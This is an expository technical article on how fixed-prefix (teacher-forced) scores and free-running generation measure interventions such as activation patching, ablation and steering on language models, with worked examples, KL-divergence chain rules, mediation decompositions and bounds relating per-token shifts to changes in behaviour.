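# Teacher-forced and free-running measurement of interventions on language models

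## What do fixed-prefix scores and free-running generation each measure?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (piece) of a text. Researchers often intervene on a model to learn how it works or to change how it behaves. They overwrite, remove or add to its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes an input), or edit its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and then look at what has changed. In teacher-forced measurement, they examine the model's next-token predictions along a text that they fixed in advance. The name comes from a training method that also feeds the model a given text. In free-running generation, they let the model write and examine what it wrote.

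Users of language models see only free-running generation, but much of what researchers know about model internals comes from fixed-prefix scores. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) remarks that almost all work in mechanistic interpretability, which explains networks by their internal parts, concerns tasks whose answer is a single token.

### From a prefix to a token

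Tokens are words or fragments of words, and the tokens that a model has in its context when it makes a prediction are its prefix. For each token in the prefix the network holds a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds twice. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits $z$ into probabilities:

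$$p(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

It follows that the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the prefix, and the network runs again. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) writes one such step as $\bar f(X)=X\,\|\,f(X)$, which applies the next-token function $f$ to the text $X$ and appends the result. A complete text produced this way is called a rollout. Teacher-forced measurement also applies $f$ at each step, but the next token in the prefix comes from a fixed text, whatever the model predicts.

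### One patch, scored twice

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the technique with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites the activation at one place, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one. If the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. The first prompt determines what the experiment can find. If the saved activations came from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the experiment would instead locate layers that carry information about the prompt's language.

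Ablation is less selective. It replaces an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset, which removes everything the component contributed, including both the landmark and the language. Steering adds a vector to the activation, usually one that points from examples without some behaviour towards examples with it.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that on the Colosseum prompt the logit of "Paris" lies 5 below that of "Rome", and on the Louvre prompt 5 above. With the patch, the gap on the Colosseum prompt shrinks to 1 below. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the movement by the distance between the two unpatched runs, which here gives

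$$\frac{-1-(-5)}{5-(-5)}=0.4$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it moved the prediction all the way.

When the patched model generates text freely, greedy decoding still produces "Rome" as the next token, because "Rome" still has the highest logit. Under sampling, if the two city names hold most of the probability, about a quarter of the rollouts begin with "Paris", up from fewer than one in a hundred before the patch. If the behaviour being measured is whether the text places the Colosseum in Paris, someone has to read each rollout to the end. One may begin with "Paris" and contradict it a sentence later, and another may begin with "the historic centre of" and name the city afterwards. The share of rollouts that show the behaviour can therefore be well above or below a quarter.

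Some behaviours have no obvious position at which to read a logit difference. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines whether models writing rhyming couplets settle on a rhyme before they write the line that ends on it. The experimenters patched in a hidden state from a run on a first line with a different rhyme, and counted the patch as a success when the model's second line moved to the other rhyme family. The rhyming word comes some tokens after the patch, at a position that depends on the words in between.

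### The two quantities

Write $p_0$ for the next-token distribution of the original model and $p_I$ for that of the model under an intervention $I$. The teacher-forced quantity needs a distribution $D$ of fixed texts $x$, each with $T$ scored positions, and a per-token score $m$, such as the logit difference between two candidate tokens:

$$\Delta_{\text{fixed}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(m\big(p_I(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)-m\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big)\right]$$

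In the Colosseum example $D$ is a set of prompts and $T=1$. The free-running quantity needs a distribution $C$ of prompts $c$ and an outcome function $B$ that takes in a whole rollout $y$, for instance 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 if it does not:

$$\Delta_{\text{free}}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_I(\cdot\mid c)}\,B(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid c)}\,B(y)\Big]$$

The two measurements differ in where the prefixes come from. $\Delta_{\text{fixed}}$ compares the models on the same prefixes, and the intervention does not change $D$. $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ compares them on prefixes that each model generates itself. The two are related, because the probability of a rollout is the product of its next-token probabilities, but neither value determines the other.

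Because the prefix is fixed, $\Delta_{\text{fixed}}$ measures only the direct effect of an intervention, the change in next-token predictions for a given text. $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ also includes the text-mediated effect, which arises when the intervention changes an early token and the model then conditions on the altered text. This difference remains whether $D$ contains human prose, templates or rollouts of the original model. The rollouts are on-policy for the original model, which generated them under the condition in question, but off-policy for the intervened model, which might have generated different text.

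A fixed-text score can also cover an answer of several tokens. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* distinguishes "next-token patching", which follows the expected answer one token at a time, from "joint-token patching", which compares the two models' distributions over whole sequences. Both use KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Even the joint version measures only the size of the shift, so it doesn't show whether the shift favours any particular behaviour.

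### When the intervention acts

The symbol $I$ does not specify when the intervention acts. A patch may act once, at a single position. A steering vector may act on all the prompt tokens and then stop, or it may continue to act on every token the model generates. An edit to the weights acts whenever the network uses those weights.

An early intervention can still affect later tokens after the researcher stops intervening, because the model stores the keys and values its attention layers computed at each earlier position instead of recomputing them for every new token. A patch on a prompt token at layer 10 changes the keys and values of the layers above it at that position. The changed entries stay in this key-value cache, and every later token can attend to them. If the researcher discarded the cache and recomputed it from the text without the patch, the intervention could affect later tokens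 only through the words it had already changed.

In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) added vectors to the cached keys and values once, after the model had processed the prompt, and then let it generate normally. Under greedy decoding, this single intervention raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 74.3 to 79.3 per cent on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, but lowered it from 68.5 to 67.2 per cent on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Their intuition for why steering at every step is unstable is that each addition passes through the remaining layers and into later tokens, where it combines with the next addition.

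Generated words can also carry the effect of an early intervention forward. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered a model only at the last token of a harmful request, and it generated "Sorry" and went on to refuse. The altered cache may have sustained the refusal, or the word "Sorry" may have done so, since few texts that open that way go on to comply. Zhu and Zhu note that their experiments do not show whether a persistent internal state or the generated tokens carried the effect.

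### Logit difference or probability

Even at a fixed position, the size of an effect depends on the unit of measurement. Adding 2 to one token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.1 per cent to 0.7 per cent, or one of 27 per cent to 73 per cent. The same contribution from a component therefore looks negligible in one prompt and decisive in another if the researcher measures effects in probabilities.

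Zhang and Nanda found a case in which this hid a component. They worked with GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention heads that push against the right name. Zhang and Nanda tested for these heads by running the model on a version of the sentence with the names swapped, restoring one head at a time from the original run, and measuring how far the original answer recovered. In the altered sentence that answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. One of the two heads scored −0.022, which was within two standard deviations of the average head, so the test missed it. They did find it when they measured logit difference, which has no floor at zero. Logit difference also cancels out the effect of any component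 that raises all names equally, and Zhang and Nanda recommend it for these reasons. The largest model they tested had 6 billion parameters.

Logit difference can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model can raise it, because damage flattens the predictions and the wrong answer, which is likelier in the altered prompt, drops further. Logit difference also doesn't show whether the model is likely to generate either answer. "Paris" may overtake "Rome" while both stay far behind "the", and then almost no rollout starts with either. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities for similar reasons. Logits show when a component pushes down an option whose probability is already near zero, while probabilities show how a token ranks in the whole vocabulary, which greedy generation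 depends on.

### Why researchers fix the text

In the invented example, the patch covered 40 per cent of the distance, but greedy decoding showed no effect. Greedy decoding hides every effect smaller than the margin, the gap between the first and second logits. This matters because many components usually contribute to a prediction and few are decisive alone. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an all-or-nothing metric may show no effect for a substantial contributor that falls short of the threshold, and the full effect for the one that happens to cross it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) scored the same patches by the fractional fall in logit difference and by the share of predictions that flipped, and argues that the logit-difference score better reflects how well a patch worked.

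Sometimes the discrete score is hardly usable. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of a model with several parallel residual streams, checked whether the model knew the answers to 21,919 factual prompts, and only 65 passed. The study measured KL divergence instead, which doesn't require the model to answer correctly before the intervention.

Sampling also adds noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates how much for a benchmark on which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Grading one sampled answer per question gives a variance of 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from sampling and 1/12 from real differences between questions. Reading the probability of the right answer directly removes the 1/6, which cuts the variance by two thirds. Making sampling less random does not have the same effect, because it pushes the chance of a correct answer on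 each question towards 0 or 1, which in this example triples the variance between questions. Reading the probability directly is not an option when the model has to reason in writing before it answers.

Fixed-prefix scores also take less compute than rollouts. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes joining the question to a given answer and running a single forward pass, which yields a prediction at every answer token. A rollout needs a new step for each token, and estimating the share of rollouts with a given outcome requires many of them. Zhang and Nanda patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn and averaged over 500 prompts, which makes 72,000 patched runs. Scoring each run with 100 rollouts of 50 tokens would take 360 million generation steps.

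The remaining argument is that a fixed text isolates one mechanism, and Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, state it most explicitly. They studied models that reason through six internal steps, each a hidden vector, before they write an answer. To see how far step $t$ influences a later step $s$, they overwrote the vector at step $t$ with zeros, let the computation run on to step $s$, and read out predictions along the correct answer $a_1,\dots,a_L$ to the problem $x$:

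$$W_{t,s}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p^{(s)}_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid a_{<\ell},x)\,\Big\|\,p^{(s)}_{\text{int}}(\cdot\mid a_{<\ell},x)\Big)$$

They say they use teacher forcing because it "isolates propagation effects from output sampling variability", which makes $W$ a steadier proxy for influence between steps, especially when answers are short or rollouts vary a lot. Only the answer is fixed here. The model recomputes the internal steps after the intervention, so $W$ includes any effect that passes through them.

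To test whether the model needs a given step, Li and colleagues let it write its answer and counted how often the answer changed. This flip rate reached 10 to 20 per cent or more in several models on GSM8K, but mostly stayed below 10 per cent on CommonsenseQA, which contains everyday multiple-choice questions. The flip rate shows whether a step matters to the written answer, while $W$ shows where the step's influence goes, including influence too weak to change the answer.

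The choice of readout can still affect the conclusion. On yes-or-no questions, teacher-forced scores suggested that the models had committed to one answer early in the six steps, but a separate probe of the same hidden states found support for the other answer until the last step. Li and colleagues therefore list the teacher-forced readout as one of the methodological choices their conclusions depend on. Another is the overwriting with zeros, which may push the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

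## How do small shifts at each token add up to a change in behaviour?

Exact formulas connect fixed-prefix scores with rollouts. In this section, $p$ is the original model (previously $p_0$) and $q$ is the model under the intervention (previously $p_I$).

A small invented example makes the formulas easy to check. Suppose a steering vector makes refusals more likely, and two tokens determine whether a reply is a refusal. The original model opens with "Sorry" 10 per cent of the time and "Sure" the other 90 per cent. After "Sorry", half the time it continues with "but" and refuses, and the other half it continues with "for", apologises for a delay and then helps. After "Sure", it always helps. The steering vector raises the chance of "Sorry" from 10 to 30 per cent and the chance of "but" after "Sorry" from 50 to 90 per cent, and changes nothing after "Sure". The refusal rate rises from 5 per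 cent (0.1 × 0.5) to 27 per cent (0.3 × 0.9).

Below, $q(\cdot\mid\text{prefix})$ includes the effect of any changes the intervention made to the key-value cache at earlier positions. A teacher-forced run measures the same $q$ only if it applies the intervention at the same positions as generation does.

### The chain rule

The KL divergence from one distribution to another is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken under the distribution named first:

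$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Swapping the two names generally changes the value. For whole texts, each model's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum over positions:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid c)}{q(y\mid c)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(y_t\mid c,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid c,y_{<t})}$$

Now average both sides over texts that $p$ writes. At position $t$, average first over the token $y_t$ with the prefix held fixed. That inner average is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. What remains is an average over prefixes, which also come from $p$:

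$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid c,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid c,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

This is the chain rule, a textbook result. Swapping $p$ and $q$ throughout gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, and the prefixes must then come from $q$. In the refusal example, the sum over both tokens depends on the source of the prefixes as follows.

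| Source of the prefixes | Sum of token-level KL(p‖q) | Sum of token-level KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model $p$ | **0.167** | 0.190 |
| Intervened model $q$ | 0.270 | **0.264** |
| Fixed texts that all open with "Sorry" | 0.627 | 0.522 |
| Fixed texts that all open with "Sure" | 0.116 | 0.154 |

Only the two values in bold are divergences between the models' distributions over whole replies. Sums over the fixed texts can be far too high or too low, depending on how often the texts include the prefix "Sorry", where the models' predictions differ most. Sums over human prose or templates can be wrong in the same way. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems*, for instance, a 2026 paper on passing hidden states between models, derives its training objective from the chain rule but describes it as only a surrogate, because the prefixes come from a dataset.

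Token-level KL divergences add up, in expectation, to the sequence-level KL when the text is sampled from the model named first in the KL. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, prove this chain rule in both directions and point out that sampling from the other model generally gives neither sequence-level divergence. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mismatch in common training code, in a penalty meant to keep a model close to a reference model. In one popular version, the penalty's expected gradient is that of the token-level KL with the reference model named first, but on text from the model being trained. No sequence-level divergence has that gradient, even in part. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses the correct pairing when it compares a base model with a trained one, computing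 KL(base‖trained) on the base model's completions and KL(trained‖base) on the trained model's.

The chain rule also applies to sums over tokens, but researchers often report means per token. If all texts have the same length, multiplying the mean by that length recovers the sum. Piskorz and colleagues note that this fails when texts differ in length and each text's sum is divided by its own length before averaging. For example, a 100-token text at 0.01 nats per token and a 900-token text at 0.001 have sums of 1.0 and 0.9, which average 0.95. The average of the two means is 0.0055, and multiplying it by the average length of 500 gives 2.75, almost three times the correct value.

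### Where a change in behaviour comes from

KL divergence gives only the size of a shift. To find the effect on a behaviour, take an outcome $f(y)$ of the whole text, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and define $V_p(s)$ as the expected outcome if the original model continues from the prefix $s$. Before the first token, $V_p$ is simply the original model's average outcome. After the last token, it equals $f(y)$. For any text, then, the gap between its outcome and the original average is the sum of the steps by which $V_p$ moved along the way:

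$$f(y)-\mathbb{E}_p[f]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V_p(y_{\le t})-V_p(y_{<t})\big]$$

All intermediate values cancel, as in a folding telescope. This holds for every text, including those that $q$ writes, so average it over texts from $q$. The value before a token is itself an average over the original model's choices, $V_p(y_{<t})=\sum_y p(y\mid y_{<t})\,V_p(y_{<t},y)$. Substituting that gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f]-\mathbb{E}_p[f]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim q}\sum_y\big[q(y\mid y_{<t})-p(y\mid y_{<t})\big]\,V_p(y_{<t},y)$$

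In reinforcement learning, this is called the performance-difference lemma. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites Kakade and Langford (2002) as one of the first references for it. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives it for models that write text token by token.

In the refusal example, the 22-point rise is the sum of two terms. At the first token, the intervention moves 20 percentage points of probability from "Sure", after which the original model never refuses, to "Sorry", after which it refuses half the time. This contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The intervened model writes "Sorry" in 30 per cent of cases, and in those cases the intervention moves 40 points from "for" to "but" at the second token. This contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

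Each term has three factors:

- the prefixes that the intervened model reaches;
- the local shift, $q-p$, at each of them;
- how much the choice of token matters, which is how far $V_p$ differs between the candidates.

Teacher forcing measures only the local shift on the prefixes in the fixed text. An intervention that replaces "begin" with "start" can produce a large KL divergence without changing any outcome of interest, because $V_p$ is about the same after either word. A shift of one percentage point towards "Sorry", which often begins a refusal, may matter much more.

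The shifts in real models can be concentrated at a few tokens. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They ran both models on text that the trained version had written for competition mathematics problems, and measured a symmetric relative of KL divergence at every token. More than 83 per cent of positions showed almost no difference for one training method, and more than 98 per cent for another. The team then let one model write and swapped in the other's choice at a small fraction of tokens. Inserting a few of the trained model's tokens into the base model's text progressively recovered the trained model's advantage, which was lost when a similarly small number of base-model tokens were inserted into the trained model's text. An average over all positions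 would therefore give little information about the effect of these few tokens.

The word alone is also not enough to identify the positions that matter. "The" was among the most frequent tokens where the models disagreed strongly, but at most of its occurrences they hardly disagreed.

### Using the original model's prefixes

Suppose a researcher knew $V_p$ but had only rollouts of the original model. She could add up the terms as before, using prefixes from $p$ instead of $q$. In the refusal example, the first term stays at 0.10, but the second shrinks from 0.12 to 0.04 because the original model writes "Sorry" only 10 per cent of the time. The sum is 0.14 instead of 0.22.

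*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the missing part exactly. Write $\rho_t$ for the ratio $q/p$ at token $t$ and $\rho_{t+1:T}$ for the product of the later ratios. The sum over the original model's prefixes then falls short of the true change by

$$\mathbb{E}_p\Big[f(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)(\rho_{t+1:T}-1)\Big]$$

Adding up the effects of shifting each token alone leaves out a remainder, and each term in that remainder multiplies a shift at one token by the shifts in the rest of the text. Suppose only "Sorry but" counts as a refusal, and the original model writes it 5 per cent of the time. The intervention multiplies the chance of the first word by 3 and of the second by 1.8, so the chance of a refusal rises from 0.05 to 0.27, an increase of 0.22. The first shift alone would add 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, and the second alone would add 0.05 × 0.8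 = 0.04. The remainder is 0.05 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.08.

The remainder is the product of the two shifts, so when both are small it is much smaller than either separate contribution. If the intervention had raised "Sorry" only from 10 to 12 per cent and "but" only from 50 to 54, the separate contributions would have been 0.010 and 0.004, and the remainder 0.0008. The original model's prefixes are therefore nearly good enough for weak interventions.

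In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study steering vectors added just before the output matrix. The gradient of the sequence-level KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models with respect to each vector has one part for the vector's effect on the current token and another for its effect on later tokens through the text. They prove that, for sequences of fixed length, an approximation of this gradient that uses only unsteered prefixes and omits the second part is correct to first order in the size of the vectors. They note that this guarantees nothing for large interventions.

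The approximation can also get worse as the text gets longer. A text of $T$ tokens has $T$ separate shifts but $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of them, so the products of shifts can add up to as much as the shifts themselves. The classical bound on the error, which is related to the error bounds in imitation learning, grows with the square of the length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates this bound for 4,096 tokens when the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 nats at any prefix. For a reward between 0 and 1, the bound is 1,677. The best of the paper's improved bounds is still 4.1, in a case where the paper assumes that the distributions over whole texts are so close that the average reward cannot change by more than 0.05.

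There is also an exact correction. Li, Wu and colleagues weight each prefix, including its newest token, by the product of the ratios $q/p$ along it. The original model's rollouts then give the right answer, as long as $p$ gives some probability to everything that $q$ might generate. However, the weights can become very large. If every token of a 200-token text is 5 per cent more likely under $q$, the text's weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, and a handful of such texts can dominate the average.

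### The direct and the text-mediated effect

The same arithmetic settles what it means to divide an effect into a direct and a text-mediated part. Statisticians call a variable through which a cause acts a mediator, and here the mediator is the text written so far. Let $M(a,b)$ be the expected outcome at some position when model $a$ makes the prediction there and model $b$ has written the prefix. For the word "but" after "Sorry", the example gives

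$$M(p,p)=0.05\qquad M(q,p)=0.09\qquad M(p,q)=0.15\qquad M(q,q)=0.27$$

The total effect is $M(q,q)-M(p,p)=0.22$. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) gives the standard definitions of its parts. The natural direct effect is the change from applying the intervention to the prediction while keeping the prefixes that the original model would have written, which is $M(q,p)-M(p,p)=0.04$. The natural indirect effect, here the text-mediated effect, is the change from using altered prefixes with an unaltered prediction, which is $M(p,q)-M(p,p)=0.10$.

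The two parts add up to only 0.14, because the remaining 0.08 requires both changes at once. There are two ways to assign this remainder. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) treats everything except the direct effect as indirect, which gives 0.04 direct and 0.18 text-mediated. Under Pearl's theorem, the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of switching the intervention off again on the intervened model's prefixes. This gives 0.10 text-mediated and 0.12 direct, the two terms of the telescoping identity. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) notes that the decomposition is not unique in general when the cause and the mediator interact. Researchers who report what share of an effect is direct therefore need to state which prefixes they measured it on, whatever design they used to estimate it.

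Measuring the effect on arbitrary fixed text corresponds to a third quantity, the controlled direct effect, for which the researcher sets the mediator, here the text, to a chosen value. *Direct and Indirect Effects -- An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2019) explains this in its account of Pearl's definitions. The effect on "but" is 0.4 if every fixed text opens with "Sorry" and zero if every one opens with "Sure". Both values correctly measure a direct effect, but neither is the direct effect on the text that the original model writes.

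### What a small KL divergence guarantees

One kind of fixed text does support a guarantee about rollouts, and that is the original model's own samples. On these, the summed token-level KL(p‖q) estimates the sequence-level $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For every yes-or-no outcome $B$ of a rollout,

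$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[B]-\mathbb{E}_p[B]\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

In the refusal example, the divergence is 0.167 nats, so no outcome rate can change by more than 0.29. The refusal rate changed by 0.22.

With other fixed texts, the sum is not a divergence between the two models' rollouts, so the inequality doesn't apply. If the intervention has no effect at any prefix in those texts, the sum is zero however much the rollouts change. Samples from $q$, scored with KL(q‖p), would also give a valid bound, but a researcher who has those samples can directly count how often the behaviour occurs in them.

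The guarantee weakens quickly with length. At an average of 0.001 nats a token, a 200-token rollout has a divergence of 0.2 nats and a bound of $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32. At 2,000 tokens the divergence is 2 nats and the bound is 1, which holds for any two models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that a bound on how similar a model's responses are to one another also grows with the square root of length, and that bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches one nat.

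How much small shifts add up depends on how many tokens the intervened model writes. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers a second model that takes over partway through a text and writes the next $k$ tokens. Any test for distinguishing its continuations from the originals has an advantage, averaged over starting points, of at most $\sqrt{k/2}$ times the square root of the average KL divergence per token.

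A mean KL divergence per token is therefore weak evidence about behaviour unless the sequence length is also given. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses this mean to judge compressed models, and states that the mean controls the average one-step deviation but not the top-ranked token, long rollouts or accuracy on downstream tasks. The paper reports top-token agreement and benchmark results separately.

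The bound is also loose for rare behaviours. Suppose the original model does something harmful in 0.1 per cent of rollouts and the divergence is 0.2 nats. Pinsker's inequality allows the rate to rise to almost 32 per cent. The step before it gives a tighter limit, because the KL divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions (harmful or not) cannot exceed the divergence between the full texts. The highest rate this permits is about 19 per cent. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, also finds the unrelaxed form much tighter than the usual relaxation when a probability is close to zero. But 19 per cent is still 190 times the original rate, so a divergence of this size does not rule out a large increase in a rare harm.

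### Leaving the topic

A two-state example shows how much can depend on what happens after a token. Suppose a text starts on topic, and the original model has a 0.001 chance of leaving the topic at each token. An intervention raises this chance to 0.01, a shift of 2.3 nats in log-odds. In the first version, a text that has left the topic never returns, while in the second it returns with probability 0.2 at each token, with or without the intervention.

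Suppose a model leaves the topic with probability 0.001 at each token, and an intervention raises this to 0.01. If the text never returns to the topic, the chance of still being on topic after 200 tokens is $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%, for the original model and $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, for the intervened one. If off-topic text instead returns with probability 0.2 at each token, the chance of being off topic soon settles at the rate of leaving divided by the sum of the rates of leaving and returning. This is 0.001/0.201, or about 0.5%, for the original model and 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%, for the intervened one.

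| | No return | Return with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Local shift on an on-topic prefix (nats of log-odds) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Off topic at token 200, original model | 18.1% | 0.5% |
| Off topic at token 200, intervened model | 86.6% | 4.8% |
| Change, in percentage points | 68.5 | 4.3 |
| Change predicted from the original model's prefixes | 147.5 | 4.5 |
| Pinsker bound from $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ | 78 | 82 |

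Both versions have the same teacher-forced score for on-topic text, 2.3 nats of log-odds or 0.0067 nats of KL(p‖q) per token, but the change in behaviour is sixteen times larger in the version without return. In the telescoping identity, this difference comes from the third factor, how much the token matters. Without return, a departure at token 180 almost always decides whether the text is off topic at token 200. With return, it shifts the probability of being off topic at token 200 by only about 1 percentage point, because the text has probably come back by then.

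The prediction from the original model's prefixes is too high here, whereas it was too low in the refusal example. If the model cannot return to the topic after leaving it, the prediction is an impossible 147.5 points. The original model is usually still on topic late in the text, so the sum keeps including new departures, but the intervened model has mostly left by then and cannot leave again. Depending on the task, the altered prefixes can strengthen or weaken the effect of later shifts.

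The bounds of 78 and 82 points hold in both versions, but they are close to the measured change only in the first. Such bounds have to cover every possible outcome of the rollout, including whether a text leaves the topic at some point in its first 200 tokens. In the version with return, the chance of this also rises from 18.1 to 86.6 per cent, because returning later doesn't undo a first departure. A researcher who checks only token 200 in the same rollouts finds a rise of 4.3 points instead of 68.5. The KL divergence is the same for both measurements, so it can't predict the size of either rise.

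On-topic text also gives no information about the chance of return. If the intervention halved that chance to 0.1, the share of texts off topic at token 200 would rise from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent, but a score on text that never leaves the topic would not change. On the original model's own samples, the summed divergence would grow only from 1.34 to 1.38 nats, because only about one token in 200 is off topic.

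## Do language models drift when they continue their own text?

Teacher forcing is also the standard way to train language models, so researchers worried about the step from fixed to generated text before they began to patch activations. A model learns only from human prefixes, but in use it continues its own text, which may contain tokens that no person would have written there. Researchers feared that this mismatch, called exposure bias, would cause the model to predict badly from its own prefixes, make more errors, and drift further and further from its training text.

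*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that teacher forcing minimises the KL divergence from the distribution of human texts to the distribution of texts that the model generates. If a model reached the minimum, its own prefixes would be distributed exactly like human ones. Exposure bias can therefore arise only because real models fall short of the minimum.

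One early remedy was scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015. During training, it replaces a growing share of the true preceding tokens with the model's own predictions. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, call its results on tasks such as image captioning promising. But the method can teach a model the wrong distribution. Suppose half of a corpus is the text "New York" and the other half is "Los Angeles", and the model's own draw always replaces the first word. The target for the second word still comes from the original text, so after "New" the model learns to predict "York" and "Angeles" equally often. Half of what it then generates is "New Angeles" or "Los York".

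Other researchers replaced teacher forcing with reinforcement learning or with adversarial training, in which a second network tries to tell generated text from human text. He and colleagues cite several comparisons in which such methods did no better than teacher forcing, or did worse, which led them to ask how large the problem was.

### The constant-error argument

The best-known argument for drift takes one line. If a model gets each token wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that a text of $T$ tokens contains no error is

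$$(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

If the error rate $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent per token, a 200-token text has a 13 per cent chance of containing no errors, so 87 per cent of such texts contain at least one. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trace versions of this argument to Yann LeCun and to older work on learning from demonstrations. They also state its assumptions, which are that each question has a single correct answer and that $\varepsilon$ is the error rate at every token when all the tokens before it are correct.

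The argument assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token of every text. Suppose instead that the model has an error rate of 10 per cent per token on one hard text in ten and makes no errors on the other nine. The average is still 1 per cent, but 90 per cent of texts are free of errors. A mean error rate from teacher forcing can't distinguish the two cases.

It also assumes that nothing can repair an error. This is true by definition when only one exact sequence counts as correct. In ordinary prose, however, a different word often works just as well, and a later sentence can correct a false one. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a program around the model could check its output and backtrack. In the off-topic example in the previous section, the chance of repair reduced the change in behaviour sixteenfold.

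### Bounds from imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert's decisions, such as those of a driver. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) treats text generation as imitation learning. The prefix is the situation, the next token is the decision, and the source of the training text is the expert. Teacher forcing then corresponds to behaviour cloning, which trains a system on the expert's decisions in situations the expert reached.

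Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average error per token on the expert's prefixes, and let one bad token cost at most 1. The regret $R$, which is the total cost of letting the model write all $T$ tokens instead of the expert, then lies in the range

$$T\varepsilon\;\le\;R\;\le\;T^2\varepsilon$$

The lower end applies when the model does as well on its own prefixes as on the expert's. The upper end covers the worst case, where a first error can happen at any of $T$ positions, with probability about $\varepsilon$ at each, and every token after it may be wrong too. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=200$, the range is 0.2 to 40 bad tokens.

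Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that loss does grow with the square of the length $T$ in some problems with only three possible situations. The growth depends on how much loss a single error can cause. If the expert could take over after any wrong decision and limit the added loss to $\mu$, then a learner trained on the situations its own decisions lead to, with the expert naming the right decision in each, has a bound proportional to $\mu T$ instead of $T^2$.

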